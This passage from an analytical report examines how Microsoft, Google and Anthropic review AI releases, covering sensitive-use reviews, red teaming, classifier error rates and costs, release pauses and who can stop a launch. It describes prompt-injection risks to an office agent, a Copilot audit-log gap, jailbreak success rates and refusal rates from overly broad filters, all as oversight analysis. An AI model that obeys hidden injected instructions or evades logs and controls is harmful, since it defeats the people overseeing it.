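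To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default, so it writes nothing until a radiologist asks. A message then warns that AI wrote the text and that it needs checking, and the draft can't enter the patient's record until the radiologist signs off on it. The team also added a way to report problems, documented the tool's limits and began with a small private preview.

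These conditions fit the risk well, but the most important one depends on a busy radiologist reading the draft carefully. Microsoft promotes the tool partly as a way to save time, which gives users a reason to skim. The company says its reviews of health products often focus on how to stop people from relying too much on the output.

Other safeguards are more technical. When Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a voice in 2024, one worry in the review was that the model might imitate a real person. The product team built a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices users can choose.

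### A review of an office agent

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office tasks in Microsoft 365. Microsoft says the agent went through a sensitive-use review before its release in 2026, as did the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Microsoft says Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. This is a little surprising, since none of the three criteria mentions agents and errors such as sending a meeting invitation to the wrong person rarely threaten human rights. Reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to a company's email could seriously hurt somebody if it went wrong, or they may now treat autonomy alone as a reason for review. Either way, the criteria leave considerable room for judgement.

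The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team and picked out three areas of risk:

- jailbreaks and instructions that an attacker has hidden in outside content
- harmful output
- inaccurate or unreliable work

The product team then built tests for these risks. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" without loss of performance, but gives no figures or baseline for comparison.

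The safeguards came next, and they limit Cowork to the data and functions its user can already access. Cowork treats outside content cautiously, flags suspected attacks to the user, and labels its output so that recipients know AI was involved. It also refuses to assess an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. This refusal is the safeguard most clearly connected to the official criteria, since a bad assessment could lead to someone losing their job.

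Cowork also asks for approval before taking "sensitive actions", according to Microsoft's *Application card*, the document that explains the product to customers. In the 2026 report's fuller description, Cowork asks before every action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This exception makes Cowork much less tedious to use, but it weakens the protection. Someone who asks Cowork to read a supplier's message and email a summary to the team has approved the email before anybody knows what the message contains.

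Microsoft opened Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. In its account, Microsoft doesn't say which safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the product team would have added anyway, so an outsider can't tell how much difference the review made.

### How Microsoft refuses a use

Microsoft rejects some uses without judging the individual case. It keeps a list of restricted uses, and the Deployer Chapter bars any deployment in a restricted category. The company added categories to cover the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly. It then wrote guidance to stop sales staff from marketing general-purpose AI for these purposes, and changed its contracts to prohibit customers from using its services for them.

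Other refusals come out of a review, such as Microsoft's decision not to supply a California police department with real-time facial recognition. The company's published descriptions of the review process don't include a formal step for refusing a project. Reviews normally end in a list of requirements, and a team that can't meet them presumably has to redesign the product or drop it. If so, some projects end without anyone recording a refusal.

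Microsoft has also withdrawn features that customers were already using. In June 2022, when it published the second edition of the Standard, it announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states and attributes such as gender and age from people's faces. Natasha Crampton, who heads ORA, said experts had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalising from facial expressions across people and places. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features.

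The company kept the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people who are blind or have low vision. This is probably the clearest public example of reviewing a use rather than a technology, because the company rejected the capability as a general service but allowed it in one product with an obvious benefit.

### What the case numbers leave out

The number of submissions has grown considerably. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had received over 900 since 2019, including 300 in 2023. By June 2026 the total was over 1,900, with more than 450 from the previous 12 months. That leaves roughly 550 for the 18 months in between, or about 370 a year.

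| Period | Cases | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% involved generative AI |
| 2024 | No total in the report's section on sensitive uses | 77% involved generative AI |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers |

In the latest year, custom systems would account for about 135 cases. Nearly 21% of them (about 28) were in healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 13) were in financial services.

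The 2026 report applies the 30% agent share to two different groups. A summary page applies it to the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases that went through routine pre-release review, while the detailed section and a passage near the start apply it to the sensitive-use cases. Both shares may happen to be about 30%, but the report gives supporting detail only for the sensitive-use share, so it is safer not to rely on the other.

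The number of cases has probably risen partly because Microsoft is building riskier products, partly because employees have become better at reporting, and partly because reviewers now classify more uses as sensitive.

The company doesn't publish how the cases ended. Neither the 2026 report nor the 2025 report's account of the programme gives the number of refusals, and the figures in the 2024 report also count submissions. Without outcomes, the totals can't show whether the reviews are strict, because a team that approved all 450 cases would report the same total as a team that blocked a hundred of them.

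Even a refusal count would need interpretation, since a low one might mean that the reviewers are lenient or that staff know the rules and don't propose hopeless projects. It would help to know how many cases reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, or refused, how many the product teams withdrew, and how often Microsoft finds a project that someone should have reported but didn't.

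Some of this information may be commercially sensitive, but totals needn't identify any customer. Microsoft already publishes a similar breakdown for the reports of AI problems that reach its security response centre. In 2025 these reports led to more than 600 full cases. Microsoft classified 28% of them as not a vulnerability, 21.3% as information disclosure and 13% as harm from AI, and it listed categories as small as 0.1%.

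### Guidance before there are rules

ORA's 2025 Emerging Technologies programme examines capabilities that formal rules may not yet cover. These include memory and computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Staff then give product teams what Microsoft calls "early steer" guidance, based on the company's AI principles.

The sensitive-uses team had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024, using what it learned from cases and from researchers. The 2025 programme seems to have made this work more regular.

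On AI memory, staff could learn from products submitted for review and from outside experts. Microsoft held a workshop with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, on how AI products build, store and use memories of people, and used the findings to refine its policies. Under the new Standard, ORA can add such lessons as a scenario requirement.

Early guidance is a reasonable answer to slow rulemaking because it is easy to revise if it proves wrong. But teams can ignore guidance more easily than a requirement, and those with the newest technology often face the most pressure to launch. A sensitive-use review can make the advice binding for a particular product, but only if the team reports it. Safeguards are weaker for a capability that doesn't clearly meet any of the three criteria.

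### A separate code for models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets out how its own models should behave. The Standard, by contrast, covers what employees must do when they build or deploy AI. THE Journal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

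Suppose a manager tells an agent to send a contract by five o'clock, but the person who must approve it has gone home. An agent that followed the draft code would miss the deadline rather than send the contract without approval. When the draft was published, Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The draft code probably came from Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's MAI models, rather than ORA. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman described a programme to build very capable AI that stays within limits and under human control, and announced a team to pursue it. The code shares the programme's name and main concern. This evidence is circumstantial, and ORA's staff may well have contributed.

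If Microsoft AI did write it, the group that trains the models is also drafting the standards for how they should behave. That group knows best what training can achieve, but it would also be under the most pressure to relax a rule that made a model less useful. It therefore matters whether anyone outside the division has to approve changes.

### Google's reviews and the end of its list of banned uses

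In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI Principles that set out seven objectives and four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

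Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, described the review process that December. A responsible-innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then. Most projects had been consistent with the principles, some had needed changes, and in a small number of cases, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service, Google had decided to hold off. This account is vague, but it includes more about outcomes than Microsoft's case totals do.

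Reuters gave a more detailed example in September 2021. A financial firm had asked Google's cloud division about using AI to decide whom to lend money to. A review committee unanimously rejected the project because the system would have to learn from past lending and could repeat its discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem, so reviewers didn't have to debate each similar request.

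In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The new version commits the company to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis justified the revision partly by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

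One argument for the change is that the old list's ban on weapons could also rule out defensive work that many people would support. Google's reviewers can still turn down a weapons project under the new principles. But where they could once point to a public promise, they now have to win an argument about risks and benefits, possibly against colleagues who want the contract. Employees and journalists have also lost a list they could check a deal against without seeing the company's risk assessment.

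## What do the engineering teams build, and how do they report what is feasible?

When a company bans a use of its AI, engineering teams build the software that applies the ban to each request, because a popular chatbot receives millions of requests a day, too many for people to read. While building it, the teams learn how well the ban can work, and sometimes the policy office has to change the ban as a result.

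### Test platforms

A shared test platform runs the same tests on many products, which makes the results comparable and saves each team from writing its own tests. Microsoft has an internal platform for benchmarks, and recently added public tests on subjects such as biology research, AI companionship and the fair representation of people. It also has a tool for outside developers, ASSERT, that turns written rules into tests.

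General tests can miss problems specific to one product. After launching the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, Microsoft AI built a separate platform for testing its image models and used it for MAI-Image-2 the following spring.

The engineers working on MAI-Image-1 used test results to adjust its safeguards. They first tested the model without filters to learn what it could produce. They then switched on filters for prompts and images, tried prompts designed to cause trouble, and added detectors for the borderline images that still got through. Next they ran a public benchmark, and then a separate check on child safety. In that check they noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested pictures of children. They made the filter more sensitive, knowing it would also block some harmless images.

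Testing the model without filters first is sensible because the team learns what would reach users if a filter failed. But Microsoft reports few numbers. For MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and judged "a very small number" potentially harmful. Even if they had found none, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000, the usual 95% upper limit), or 1,500 per million images.

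### The red team

Red teams look for failures that nobody has written a test for yet. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. The company doesn't define an operation, so a typical one could be a quick look at a feature or weeks of work on a new model.

The team appears to have started on the research side of the company. According to Pahuja, it began within Dean Carignan's team, who now works in the Office of the Chief Scientist, and later joined the security organisation. Pahuja's article doesn't give a date or reason for the move, but the move makes sense because security staff already attack their own company's systems and have procedures for rating flaws and getting them fixed. Microsoft now uses one published scale to rate both AI security flaws and harmful content.

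The move carries some risk. Carignan says that good red teaming takes empathy for users as well as machine-learning and engineering skills. A security team may think more about attackers than about ordinary users, such as a lonely teenager who gets a bad answer.

People lead the operations, but they use software to test more than they could by hand. In 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, an open-source tool that sends a system large numbers of test prompts and scores the replies, so that specialists can focus on the worrying ones. A newer tool, RAMPART, runs repeatable tests of whether a system still meets its stated safety and security claims. With this kind of tool, teams can write a test for a flaw that took an expert a week to find and run it after every update.

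The company needs outsiders for some subjects. In the year to June 2026 it used ten firms with general red-teaming experience, and another eight firms and government institutes that know about biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It is also recruiting a wider network, starting with 18 universities on six continents.

### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier is a model that flags or blocks harmful requests and outputs. It typically gives each exchange a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless requests. The MAI-Image-1 team changed this threshold.

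Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written set of rules that it calls a constitution. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude, the company's model, should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic conversations, both allowed and forbidden, and trains the classifiers on them. This ties policy to engineering unusually closely, because when a rule changes, engineers can generate new conversations and retrain the classifiers.

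Other safeguards deal with instructions that attackers hide in documents or web pages. Microsoft has a classifier for these called Prompt Shields. It also uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request.

### Permissions and monitoring

A classifier checks text, but an AI agent can also do damage by deleting a file or paying the wrong supplier. Permission controls limit what the agent can do, whatever text it has read.

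Microsoft's system gives each agent its own identity, much as a company gives each employee an account. A separate policy lists which tools and data the agent may use and under what conditions. For example, a company could let an invoice agent read suppliers' emails and prepare payments, but require a person to approve any payment above $1,000. Administrators can also block an agent or revoke its access.

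Permissions are valuable because they still work when an attacker has fooled the model. But somebody has to set them sensibly, and they provide little protection if an agent has access to everything. Microsoft has also been running workshops that teach its engineers to work out how an agent could go wrong before they build it, and more than 3,000 have attended.

After launch, engineers rely on logs. A newer Microsoft system searches Microsoft 365 Copilot logs for attacks, both as they happen and afterwards. Searching afterwards helps detect attacks that unfold over several messages, each of which may look harmless.

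Logs can have gaps. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, which customers use to see who has opened what. A second Microsoft logging system did record the activity. Microsoft staff analysed more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers, and fixed it. Microsoft responded well, but it needed outsiders to find the gap, and it would have had much less to search without the second set of logs.

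### Why most alarms can be false

Engineers' most useful contribution to a rule is often some arithmetic. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. Each day it flags 9,000 real violations and 99,900 harmless requests, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

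In general:

share of flags that are right = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of requests that break the rule, t is the share of violations the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Because violations are so rare, f matters far more than t. If the classifier caught every violation but f stayed at 1%, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of the original classifier's flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

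An engineer who reports only that a classifier "catches 90% of violations" therefore leaves out most of what the policy office needs. A feasibility report would give both error rates, an estimate of how common violations are, and the work needed to handle the flags. Checking every flag in this example, at two minutes each, would take more than 450 employees working eight-hour days.

The policy office then has several options. The table compares three of them with the original rule, again using invented numbers.

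| Choice | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original rule | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Narrow the rule | 4,500 | 500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| Add a second check | 8,550 | 1,450 | 1,998 | 81% |
| Accept more misses | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,990 | 41% |

**Narrowing the rule.** Under the table's assumptions, a narrower rule covers only the 5,000 clearest violations, and the classifier then wrongly flags just 0.1% of other requests. But the narrower rule also allows the other 5,000 requests that the broader rule covered. A company can also narrow the group of users a rule applies to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial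 work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

**Adding a second check** means running a slower, better classifier on only the 108,900 flagged requests. In the table, it confirms 95% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless requests. This looks like the best choice if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both misclassify the same chemistry homework, the second check removes few false alarms.

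Engineers can accept more misses by raising the threshold, so that the classifier catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. That may be fine for a rule against rude jokes, but it would be a bad choice for a rule against helping with nerve agents.

The company can also delay the launch while engineers improve the classifier, or launch anyway and accept the false alarms. Microsoft accepted them for child safety on MAI-Image-1, where failing to block a harmful image is much worse than blocking a harmless one, such as a picture of a trampoline.

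### What a real safeguard costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its classifiers, which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

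An extra 23.7% is a lot for a company that spends billions on computing. The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduces the cost by adding a second check. The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it writes an answer:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. If the score is high enough, the system also runs a larger classifier on the exchange and combines the two results.

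The saving is easy to work out. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of requests, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In an earlier design, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂, the compute used by the second stage, is set to 1, that design's total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

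They compared four designs, counting the cost of the older system as 100%:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that examines both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small language model | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

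The last row comes from a month-long "shadow" deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the engineers recorded the system's decisions without letting them affect users. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to computation in total, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop only about a third. The 0.05% covers every request the system flagged, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of them were harmless and wrongly flagged.

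These figures are for a narrow set of rules, and broader rules are likely to have greater drawbacks. The safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, also covered cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic gives only that upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. But the company says the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests.

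Anthropic reduced the harm of each false alarm by sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student whose homework sets off the filter still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

This is less useful to people who need to know which model they are using. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the older model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every prompt. Safeguards can also lower a model's scores. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, cites Anthropic's results for the next version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. The model scored 55.8% with the public safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter ones for approved users.

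### When the filters hold up a release

Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026 with an imprecise biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that using a very broad classifier let the company release the model while research on a more precise one continued. The alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards were much better. Customers complained about the safeguards, among other things, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September version as partly a response to their feedback.

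By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Johnson (2026) quotes the reason in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*: the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

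Amodei announced a second delay in the same essay, which some news coverage confused with the release pause. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. The release pause applies to models that Anthropic could otherwise have launched, and it is the clearer case of an engineering limit determining policy.

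Amodei doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or flagged too many harmless ones, but the first seems more likely. If false alarms had been the only problem, Anthropic could have launched with an overly broad filter, as it did in June. Misses are also more dangerous when the model is more capable, so a classifier that was good enough for the last model may need to be improved for the next.

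The passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far short the classifiers fell or check that they have improved enough when the pause ends. The company's sacrifice is also hard to estimate. Delayed launches cost revenue, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

### When "not feasible" means "not a priority"

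An engineer who calls a safeguard infeasible might mean that nobody knows how to build it, that it would take ten people who are busy with something else, or that it won't be ready by the launch date. A policy office that doesn't know which the engineer means may weaken a rule for no good reason.

Anthropic had a case like this in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with safeguards against some requests about developing frontier language models and didn't tell users when these affected their answers. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be more robust. It said it had used hidden ones to ship quickly with few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would start showing users when a request went to an older model.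 The change came within weeks of the launch on 9 June, so visible safeguards were feasible, though not by that date and perhaps not with so few false alarms.

The classifiers are another example of how staffing can change what is feasible. In early 2025 an engineer could honestly have said that screening every conversation added too much overhead. A year later the overhead was about 1%, because Anthropic had paid a team to work on the problem. A company can also do this on a larger scale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

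Every company has limited staff, and some safeguards aren't worth the effort. But senior managers should choose openly between a safeguard and a product feature, and engineers who report only that a safeguard is "not feasible" make that choice for them.

The simplest protection is for the policy office to ask how many people and how much computing engineers would need to make a classifier meet a target, and by what date, instead of asking whether it can be done. Engineers may still exaggerate, but they have to give an estimate that somebody can question. Shared records also help. Microsoft says its internal tools let product, governance and leadership teams see the same test results and incident data, which makes it harder for a product team to understate how well a safeguard works. An employee who thinks a team is making technical excuses can also use the company's whistleblower process.

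Outsiders can provide another check. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can test whether a safeguard works, but can less easily tell whether the company could have built a better one with more staff.

Published costs help to fill that gap. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cheap first classifier to decide which conversations need a closer look. Two developers have now described such a system, and one has put its cost at about 1%, so another developer that calls it unaffordable should have to explain why.

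## How do the three functions pass one release between them, and who decides?

Microsoft has published a case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, covering them from training data to the months after launch. It is the company's fullest account of a release, but it usually credits "the team" without saying which function that is. Some gaps in the table are therefore filled from Microsoft's descriptions of its general process, and the entries on research and policy are partly inference.

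| Stage | Who acts | What they hand over | What can send the product back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Model developers, under the policy office's rules | A list of priority risks | A new capability or use |
| Measure | Developers and central testers, with methods from research | Test results | Harmful images that get past the filters |
| Reduce | Engineers | Cleaner training data, filters and thresholds | A failed retest |
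| Review | Assessment teams, which for generative AI include policy staff | A judgement on the results and safeguards | An unmet requirement |
| Release | Platform and application engineers | The product, its documentation and extra controls | Problems in the new setting |
| Monitor | Product and security teams | Reports and patterns of misuse | An incident |

### MAI-Image from design to launch

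The developers chose three priorities: explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Guided by these priorities, they removed violent and sexually exploitative images from the training data, then tested and adjusted the filters for the same kinds of content.

Stereotyping is missing from the list. An image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman does the kind of harm that Microsoft's researchers have spent years learning to measure. The developers may have tested for it anyway, since the company's test platform covers fair representation. But if builders choose the priorities alone, later reviewers start from the builders' list and can easily miss the same risks.

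The policy office joined earlier on Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, because the product needed a sensitive-use review. Microsoft says ORA and the product team identified two main risks, unreliable sources and missing context. A user with calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight. Engineers then designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. Each function's contribution is much easier to see in this case.

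MAI-Image-2 started with its predecessor's filters. Staff found a few doubtful images, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, but saw no pattern in them. They therefore rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

That changed when Microsoft prepared to offer the model to outside developers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The team ran central evaluations, then added classifiers, protections against misuse and stricter filters for images involving children. The central tests may have caught something the developers had missed, or outside developers may pose different risks. Either would be a good reason to test again when a model moves to a new setting.

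Engineers added another layer of safeguards when they put the models into Bing Image Creator, a consumer product. They used automated evaluators to sort the models' behaviour into safe, problematic and ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, the product can use hidden instructions to steer the models towards a more cautious response instead of blocking the request. Other automated evaluators check the finished images.

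Microsoft says assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint, but it doesn't identify these teams or describe a case in which they sent a model back. Every specific change in the case study follows from a test rather than a reviewer's objection. The developers may have fixed the problems before review, which is how a good process should work, or the review may have added little.

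### How Microsoft sorts nearly 2,500 releases

From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for pre-release review, or about ten per working day. ORA couldn't give each one the attention it gives a sensitive use, so Microsoft sorts them first.

An undated article by Microsoft about its IT division describes the workflow tool that handles this. Combined with the 2026 report, it gives roughly the following process:

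1. During design, the engineering team registers the system, describes it and enters the name of the responsible-AI champion who should review it.
2. The team answers a few factual questions, and the tool selects the requirements that apply. A product for outside customers, for instance, can bring in different requirements from an internal one.
3. Before launch, the team documents the data the system uses, the harms it could cause and the safeguards against them.
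4. Experts from ORA, security, privacy and other teams review projects that involve generative AI or sensitive uses.
5. The project can go live once it has cleared its requirements and reviews.

Microsoft recently updated the rules that sort products by risk. It also added quality checks to make sure each assessment suits the product, but hasn't said how many cases staff recheck or how often they find a mistake.

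### When product teams classify their own risk

The team building a product usually knows it best and can answer a few questions about it much faster than an expert could work out what it does, which leaves experts more time for difficult cases. Asking the team for facts is better than asking it to rate its own risk, because a reviewer can check a fact, such as whether the product sends emails, but would have to argue about a rating like "medium risk".

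However, a team that wants to launch has a reason to choose the answer that brings fewer requirements, and even an honest team can choose the wrong one. For example, one of the IT division's projects is an agent that tells employees what the campus restaurants are serving. Microsoft suggests it could be especially helpful to people with allergies, and a wrong answer about nuts could put one of them in hospital. But a developer thinking about lunch menus might well answer "no" to a question about health risks.

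Another problem is that teams answer the first questions during design, before they have seen many test results. The developers of MAI-Image-1, for example, discovered only through testing that the model depicted children when the prompt hadn't requested them. A team that had truthfully said its product wasn't meant to depict children would need to change its answer after a result like that.

Quality checks help, but random ones would miss most mistakes. Suppose 250 of 2,500 products are high-risk and teams wrongly classify 20 of those as low-risk. If staff recheck a random 10% of the 2,270 products classified as low-risk, they review 227 and find, on average, two of the 20 mistakes. Staff would do better to concentrate on products with warning signs, such as a description that mentions children when the answers don't.

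Champions provide a further check, though they are better placed to help a team that wants to do the right thing than to stop one that doesn't. They know the products and can raise problems during design, when changes are easy to make. But they work inside the product groups, so they may share the team's deadline, and their managers may care more about the launch than the review.

### Who settles a disagreement

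Suppose researchers find that an image generator stereotypes people. ORA wants to delay the release, and engineers say a fix would take two months, but the product's managers want to launch next week.

Microsoft's structure suggests a route for the dispute, although the company doesn't set out a formal procedure. Each organisation within a division has a lead champion or several co-leads. Above them, each division has a responsible-AI leader, who puts policy changes into practice, and a corporate vice president, who connects the division to the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council.

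The choice of leaders makes sense. In 2023 Crampton, ORA's head, wrote that she reported to Smith and that Scott oversaw Microsoft Research. If that is still true, policy staff and researchers can take a dispute to two people who are senior to both sides and used to working together. If Smith and Scott disagreed, the decision would presumably go to chief executive Satya Nadella, who supported the Council's creation.

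The Council can handle only a tiny share of disputes, though, because it holds oversight meetings quarterly and more than 600 generative AI cases come in between meetings. Its leaders can presumably deal with an urgent case sooner, but people below them must settle nearly everything.

The Council's membership may also matter. In 2023, Microsoft said the Council brought together senior business leaders with research, policy and engineering staff, including members of ORA and the Aether committee. The 2026 report says it is made up of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Microsoft may only have changed the description, and ORA's staff may still attend. But if the specialists lost their seats, the Council now consists mainly of people with products to ship, who have the authority to enforce a decision but also the most to lose from a delay.

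### Does ORA report to Smith or to the board?

Microsoft's article on the IT division says that ORA "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors", but Crampton said in 2023 that she reports to Smith. Her statement is better evidence because she was describing her own job, while the article was explaining the company's processes to customers.

The two statements are compatible if "reports into" means giving the board information. According to the 2026 report, responsible-AI leaders regularly meet with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee so the committee can follow their progress and discuss risks. This is different from reporting to a manager who sets budgets and can overrule a decision.

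According to an older article in UC Today, a trade publication, ORA reports to the senior leadership team, which decides the most sensitive questions. The article is poor evidence about the current arrangement because it names John Thompson as Microsoft's chairman, a post he left in 2021.

There may now be a manager between Crampton and Smith. Teresa Hutson, head of the Trusted Technology Group, and Crampton, chief responsible AI officer, both signed the company's announcement, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). That could mean ORA belongs to Hutson's group, but a joint signature doesn't establish that one manages the other.

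So ORA almost certainly reports to Smith, directly or through another manager, and the board oversees the programme less directly. This gives ORA some independence from the heads of product divisions, who can't simply order it to approve a launch, but it doesn't make ORA independent of Microsoft's executives. If Smith sided with a product team, Crampton could presumably raise the matter with the board committee, but Microsoft doesn't say that the committee could reverse the decision.

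### Advice and vetoes

Microsoft is much clearer about who oversees the work than about who can stop a release:

| Person or group | Stated role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Tests the product and fixes problems | Can hold back its own launch |
| Champion | Advises teams and reviews impact assessments | Unstated |
| Division leader and corporate vice president | Put the rules into practice in their division | Unstated, but a vice president can probably delay products they run |
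| ORA and other release reviewers | Check that a product meets its requirements | Implied, because a product must clear review |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the programme and gives strategic guidance | Unstated |
| Executive officers or their delegates | Decide whether to deploy a frontier model | Explicit |
| Board committee | Follows progress and discusses risks | Unstated |

The product team can stop a release. The staff behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's website, run automated tests of whether the agent is safe and whether its answers match their sources. They halt deployment if the results are too poor. This works well as long as nobody lowers the required scores to meet a deadline.

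It is harder to tell whether release reviewers decide or only advise. Microsoft describes central review as a way to "verify" that teams have dealt with the risks, which sounds as if reviewers can block a release. But the 2026 report also says that teams submitted the nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance", and a team can ignore guidance. The requirement to clear review suggests that ORA can at least withhold approval. Microsoft doesn't say who could grant an exception. If a product executive can waive the requirement, ORA's role is only advisory.

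Rules can also block a release without anyone debating the individual case, as when Microsoft bars a restricted use. For the most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) names the people who make the final decision.

Under the framework, Microsoft checks its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous capabilities during training and again before deployment. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment and a rating of low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model rates high if it would meaningfully help someone with a general science education make and use a known chemical weapon. If a model rates high or critical, staff have to add safeguards until the risk is low or medium. If they can't, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist.

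Even a model that reaches this level needs approval. The company's executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation that argues three things:

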